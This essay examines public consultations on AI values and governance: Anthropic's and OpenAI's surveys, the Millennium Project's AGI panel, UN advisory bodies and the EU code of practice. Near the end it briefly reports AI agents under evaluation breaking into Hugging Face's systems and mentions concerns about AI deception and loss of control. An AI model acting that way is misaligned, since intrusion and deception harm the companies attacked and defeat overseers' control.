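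The legal scholar Gilad Abiri objects that the new document's 79 pages never mention the 2023 experiment. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), he argues that Anthropic proved public input was feasible, and in some respects produced a better model, and then ignored the evidence. He describes the 50% overlap between the two earlier constitutions as 50% divergence. That overstates the conflict, because people can leave a principle off a list without opposing it. For example, Anthropic's staff presumably did not object to the principle "Choose the response that is most friendly", even though their list omitted it.

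Given the disability principle, it is also too strong to say that Anthropic has ignored public input overall. Under the new constitution, Claude is meant to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal rigour, which is close to the impartiality that the public wanted. But Anthropic's staff could easily have arrived at this without the votes. Abiri makes a stronger case that publishing a constitution does not make its authors accountable to the people it affects.

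Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions in 2026 with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. One conversation, about how mentors help people keep to their values, led to an experiment in which researchers gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a reminder of its ethical commitments. Misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests, but the researchers do not yet know how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from pausing to call it.

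These discussions could influence a system's design more directly than most surveys can, but they are still an experiment. Anthropic says only that they "might inform" the constitution and its training. The participants were included for their expertise, so they can't represent the public.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. It had already sought public input in June 2023, when it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on a pilot that ranked the US public's concerns about AI risks. The pilot would inform OpenAI's evaluations and model release criteria, according to OpenAI Forum's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*.

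OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a larger exercise with about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. All could read English, and a third lived in the United States. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking, all without reading the Model Spec.

To find where people disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model use it to rank the same responses. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Random rankings would have agreed 50% of the time if OpenAI counted pairs of responses. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that a different model might read the same rules differently, so some of the disagreement may have been with the model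 rather than the Model Spec.

The company then tried two ways of finding changes that would reduce the disagreement. In one, a model proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against participants' explanations. The researcher, unlike the automated approach, noticed that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

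The proposals went to an internal review. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, the outcomes included these:

| Participants' preference | Outcome | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad or unspecified audience | Accepted as a clarification | The existing rule was ambiguous |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Refused | Risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
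| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed | More research and product work needed |

OpenAI's refusal to allow political targeting can be defended. A participant who ranks four responses sees one message to one user, which may be harmless, rather than a campaign sending a different message to each of a million voters. But OpenAI could have described such a campaign to participants and asked them again, as the organisers of a Delphi survey would. It did not show them its final proposals. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* still prohibits individualised campaign messages, even if a person reviews them before they are sent.

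In January 2026 OpenAI researchers published more of the data. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned participants' comments into criteria for judging responses to 986 prompts. One prompt is about whether universal basic income would help the US economy. Under the condensed criteria, a response should give evidence from real trials, present arguments on both sides, discuss incentives to work, and not suggest that poorer people are lazy.

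In the full version, an item's weight depends on its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If two items have the same average rating, one rated by 16 people counts only twice as much as one rated only by the participant who wrote it. The condensed version keeps at most four compatible items per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. In a follow-up with 982 people, participants preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. The criteria are a research tool, and OpenAI does not present them as its own rules.

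### The BGI Nexus survey

The SingularityNET Foundation, which promotes AGI, runs an open survey through its initiative BGI Nexus. Respondents describe their hopes and fears, the biggest ethical and safety issues, and the AI projects they would most like to see. They also say who should decide how AI develops, how much influence they feel they have, and how the public could have an effective say. None of the questions mentions AGI, though the introduction says the foundation is working towards "Beneficial AGI".

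The organisers say they may use the answers in research, in talks with governments, or to guide how SingularityNET develops and governs AI. They do not seem to have published any results or design changes. In a separate exercise, BGI Nexus showed people pairs of proposals from a set of 25 and asked which was the better use of grant money. A vote like this is closer to a decision than an open question about people's hopes, because it produces a ranking that a funder can follow.

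### Who decides?

The table shows who made each decision in the two best-documented exercises.

| Decision | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's survey |
|---|---|---|
| What to ask | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | OpenAI |
| How to word the proposals | Participants first, then both organisations | OpenAI's researchers and an AI model |
| What to discard | The Collective Intelligence Project, then participants' votes with a cut-off set by the organisers | OpenAI |
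| Whether to change a product | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Critics of such exercises can draw on *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, a 1969 article by Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on involving residents in urban programmes. The lowest two of her ladder's eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, only look like participation. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), officials may inform people and listen to them but keep the right to decide, which Arnstein called tokenism. Citizens have real power only on the top three rungs (partnership, delegated power and citizen control).

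The OpenAI and BGI Nexus surveys belong on the consultation rung. Collective Constitutional AI is harder to place because votes largely determined the research model's principles, which is close to delegated power, but participants had no power over the models that Anthropic sold. Anthropic doubts that its own team could have trained the models without close help from the method's inventors, so a public body repeating the exercise would need a developer's cooperation.

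The developers do not claim to have given the public decision-making power. Huang and colleagues avoid presenting their participants as speaking for the American public, and OpenAI lists legitimacy among the limitations of its work. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that any employee can propose changes to the document, staff from many departments approve them, and public feedback has led to many changes. It also argues that a published document lets outsiders tell whether a behaviour is intended or a mistake.

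This reply has some merit. A thousand people recruited by a company have no mandate to bind everyone else, and they aren't accountable if a rule causes harm. That is a reason not to give a survey the final say, but it doesn't justify leaving the final say with the company. Abiri wants public institutions to have that authority, with citizens helping to draft the principles. A developer could also give the public more influence without waiting for such institutions, by promising in advance to adopt any proposal that passes a set threshold unless an independent panel finds it dangerous.

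### From chatbots to AGI

All these exercises concerned the chatbots of their time. The public's constitution contains principles that would matter more for AGI, such as choosing the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans", but the researchers tested it on questions and conversations, which gave the system no opportunity to take control of anything. Training on a principle makes a behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it, so such training cannot replace the off-switch that the Millennium Project's panel wanted.

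AI developers will probably still need to ask people about their values. OpenAI argues that more capable models need fewer instructions on how to do a task well, but that intelligence alone is not enough to decide which trade-offs to make. It expects unclear rules to cause more problems as systems act more independently, and trust to depend increasingly on qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as staying within the scope of a task and avoiding unpleasant surprises.

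The survey method would have to change more. Most people can compare four answers about basic income in a few minutes, but they could not easily compare four ways of running a hospital for a year, especially if the differences lay in thousands of small decisions. Organisers could instead ask patients and staff which decisions need a person's approval, as in the earlier welfare office example.

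## Have consultations changed laws or institutions?

The Millennium Project's study probably led to an expert panel on AGI, but no law or UN body appears to have come from that panel's work. Official consultations have been more closely tied to decisions. The UN created two bodies that its own advisers had recommended, and an EU code for AI developers changed between drafts. It is harder to show that the people consulted caused either outcome.

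### What would count as influence?

A consultation influenced a law or institution if we can trace a change to what people said and the change would probably not have happened without their comments. Suppose a government drafts a rule that gives AI companies 30 days to report a serious accident, a nurses' union asks for seven days, and the final law says seven. If the health minister had promised seven days before the consultation opened, the union's comment probably made no difference. But if officials explain that they shortened the deadline because nurses had described a danger nobody else had raised, the case for influence is strong.

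The order of events alone is weak evidence of influence. On 28 May 2025 the AGI panel released a report calling for an observatory to track progress towards AGI. Six days later the OECD introduced indicators of AI's capabilities. Glenn's *AGI Governance and the United Nations* describes these indicators as a way to measure that progress. Nobody could have designed them in six days, so the panel's published report cannot have caused them.

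Running a consultation can also have influence even if the answers have none. An organiser may gain a reputation from running a large survey and use that reputation to promote ideas they already held. To find out whether the answers mattered, we have to ask whether different answers would have led to a different result.

### From a survey to a panel

The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly is an association of the Assembly's former presidents, founded in 1992. It is not a UN organ and cannot pass resolutions, but its members know how the UN works and whom to contact there. At its 2024 meeting in Seoul, the Council called for a panel of AGI experts to advise the Assembly. According to The Millennium Project, the Council asked Jerome Glenn to form and chair the panel on the basis of the project's study.

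The wording of the Council's declaration supports this account. David Wood quotes it at length in *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), on his blog dw2. The declaration's definition of AGI is very close to the one in the Millennium Project's 2023 survey, so either Glenn or someone who had read his work probably supplied the text.

Whether the study itself persuaded the Council is less clear, because Glenn was also campaigning. He had already called for a UN convention on AGI and an agency to enforce it, the University of Turku reports. In September 2024, 230 people signed The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), which asked for a special session of the Assembly on AGI. But earlier international efforts had focused on narrower forms of AI, according to the Council's declaration, and a group of former diplomats would probably not have chosen AGI as its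 subject without Glenn's study or his campaign. His work as a whole therefore passes the test for the panel's creation.

The panel was not an independent check on the study. Of its nine members, Yoshua Bengio and Jaan Tallinn were among the study's 55 experts, Mariana Todorova wrote one of its scenarios, and Stuart Russell had contributed a comment to its 2024 report. Counting Glenn, at least five people on the panel had links to the study. The panel delivered its report to the Council in Bratislava in April 2025. By the time the report was made public in May, it had also gone to the President of the General Assembly, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025).

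### Which answers reached the panel's report?

The panel proposed a special session of the General Assembly to discuss four further measures:

- An observatory would track research relevant to AGI and give governments early warnings.
- An international system would identify good practices and certify AGI as secure and trustworthy.
- A framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves details for later, would manage risks and share benefits.
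- A study would examine whether a UN agency for AGI is feasible.

The table compares these proposals with the Millennium Project's survey results. The figures are the shares of respondents who rated a rule 9 or 10, or who rated a governance model's likely effectiveness high or very high.

| Survey item | Result | Closest match in the panel's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| AGI cannot disable a human-controlled off-switch | 75% | None specifically, though the convention would define "red lines or tripwires" |
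| AGI must identify itself as AI | 74% | None specifically, though certification would cover non-deceptive behaviour |
| Developers prove safety before the UN certifies a national licence | 57% | International certification |
| Proof of alignment with agreed principles | 50% | Certification would verify alignment with human values |
| TransInstitution working with narrow AI | 50.3% | None |
| UN AGI agency | 46.2% | A feasibility study |

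The panel mostly proposed institutions and left the most popular design rules for later. This was sensible, since the General Assembly can set up an observatory much more easily than it can specify an off-switch. But the panel also did not follow the survey's ranking of institutions, since it left out the TransInstitution, the joint monitoring body that received the best rating.

If the survey answers influenced the panel, they most likely did so in its treatment of the proposed UN agency. Fewer than half of respondents expected such an agency to be very effective, and the panel asked only for a feasibility study. However, anyone used to diplomacy might have asked for a study first anyway, because governments can agree to one without committing to an agency. The 2024 open letter had also been cautious, asking for a convention that "could lead to" an agency.

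The survey's first six questions already assumed that an agency would exist, so the idea did not come from the respondents. Glenn was not the only person to suggest one. In a later briefing, he quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that the world may need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The panel would probably have made similar proposals even if the survey's ratings had been quite different, which suggests that the answers themselves had little effect on the proposals.

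### What the UN did next

Glenn gained access to senior people at the UN but did not get the special session he wanted. He reports in his slides that guests discussed the panel's report at a dinner in honour of Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's new president. In March 2026 the Club of Rome, an association concerned with humanity's long-term problems, published another appeal, the *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly*. Its signatories, including Glenn, again asked for a special session, and also for a working group on AGI within the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate body of 40 experts.

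*Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a May briefing for the Council of Presidents, still listed the session as something for member states to request. Glenn also relayed a message from Bengio, who by then co-chaired the scientific panel. Bengio regretted that the panel had no AGI working group, although one group was studying misalignment. He wrote that most members worried more about current harms, inequality and human rights, and that both academics and members with industry ties resisted more hypothetical subjects. He expected the panel to mention deception by AI, but not to mention loss of control as a plausible consequence.

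In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report that went further than Bengio had expected. In the executive summary, the panel warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that the gap between AI's abilities and risk management may lead to catastrophe. But none of the report's seven areas, as listed by the United Nations (2026), is specifically about AGI. The introduction mentions AGI as one of several things that people have meant by "AI".

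An AGI working group could not have recommended a special session anyway. According to a United Nations transcript of the launch, Bengio and his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, explained that the scientific panel presents evidence and does not recommend policies. Bengio argued that recommendations would politicise its work. Governments seek agreement on policy in a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

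The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Chinese business news site 每经网 reported in *首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行* (2026) that about 1,500 delegates would discuss four priorities: AI's opportunities and effects, unequal access and skills, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. AGI was not a separate priority, though it could come up under the third or fourth. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that the meeting ended with a call for an inclusive and collaborative system of global governance.

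That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September the scientific panel published its first thematic brief, on loss of human control. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system, "not a laboratory". Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

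These events brought the UN much closer to the AGI panel's concerns, and Bengio had served on both panels. But the incident explains the timing of the brief better than the AGI panel's report does, and it gave members who disliked hypothetical risks an actual case to study. The AGI panel may have helped some diplomats understand the subject sooner, but there is no sign that the brief depended on it.

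Governments had also become far more interested in AI in general. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that 128 of the 194 statements in September's General Debate mentioned AI, while only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. The increase probably has many causes, including chatbots and competition between the United States and China.

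American opposition is the main obstacle to the panel's larger proposals. In September, President Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI, as Borenstein reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026). A majority of UN members can call a special session without American consent, but an agency's inspectors would miss most of what they were supposed to inspect if they could not enter American data centres. According to the scientific panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

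By early December 2026, the Assembly did not appear to have called the session. Wood had been pessimistic from the start and urged readers of his blog to press their foreign ministries to make time for it. The panel's report therefore does not count as having changed any UN institution, though it still could if governments take up one of its proposals.

### The UN's own consultation

The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue came from a different process. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General convened an advisory body of 39 people from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, the body wrote an interim report in under two months, then consulted more than 2,000 people over five months, and finished its final report in under another three months.

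The table compares two recommendations from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, with what the UN created.

| | Recommended in September 2024 | Created |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Independent experts serving in a personal capacity | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
| Its publications | An annual report, quarterly digests on development goals, and reports on new risks as needed | An annual report, and briefs on emerging issues |
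| Policy dialogue | Twice a year, for governments and others | Geneva in July 2026, then New York in May 2027 |

The match is close. The General Assembly established both bodies in August 2025, building on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement among UN members. But the advisory body published its final report on 19 September 2024, three days before governments adopted the Compact. By then negotiators had been working on the text for months, so the final report can hardly have given them the idea. The advisory body could have influenced them earlier, through its interim report and its members' contacts with governments.

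The AGI panel cannot be credited with the creation of the scientific panel, which the Assembly established three months after the AGI panel's report came out. The AGI panel already knew that the scientific panel was coming and suggested that the proposed observatory use that panel's expertise.

There is therefore a good case that the advisory body influenced the UN's institutions, but a weaker one that the 2,000 people it consulted did. The consultation took place between the interim report, which outlined principles for new institutions, and the final report, which recommended particular ones. But a body with a year to produce recommendations would probably have become more specific anyway. The advisory body also cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a precedent for the scientific panel, but that example is so well known that the body's members hardly needed a consultation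 to find it.

People outside the advisory body may have had more effect on the details or on the attention it paid to poorer countries. The final report points out that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were party to none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI, while seven rich countries were party to all of them. But we would need evidence that the consultation brought this problem to the body's attention, and its members had probably already noticed it, since they came from every region.

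### One provision in the EU's code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. General-purpose AI means models that can do many kinds of tasks, including today's chatbots, a much broader category than AGI. Independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code came out in July 2025. Comparing these versions makes it easier to see what changed.

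In the code's second draft, large-scale illegal discrimination was one of the systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models would have to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of additional risks they could consider. Civil society groups objected, as did members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act, because the change seemed to make protecting fundamental rights optional.

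The final code partly reversed the change. Developers who sign it must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks. But discrimination is still not one of the four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer must therefore consider whether its model could cause large-scale discrimination, but may conclude that a full assessment is unnecessary.

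The partial reversal followed the objections and addressed their main point, so it passes the first half of the test fairly well. The second half is less certain because the AI Act itself defines systemic risk to include serious effects on fundamental rights, and the EU's lawyers might have insisted on the correction even if nobody had complained. The politicians who objected also had more power than ordinary participants. If their letters caused the reversal, it was partly the result of lobbying by lawmakers that coincided with a consultation.

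The earlier change is harder to explain. Companies had an interest in a shorter list of required assessments, but the drafters may also have thought that discrimination depends more on how a business uses a model than on the model itself. The drafters do not appear to have published a record linking either change to particular comments.

Organisers could make a consultation's influence much easier to establish by writing down what they intend to decide before they read any comments. Afterwards, they could publish that record alongside the final decision, the comments that changed their minds and their reasons for rejecting the others, so that readers could compare the two decisions. Organisers might still exaggerate how open-minded they had been, but they would find it harder to present a decision they had already made as a response to the public.
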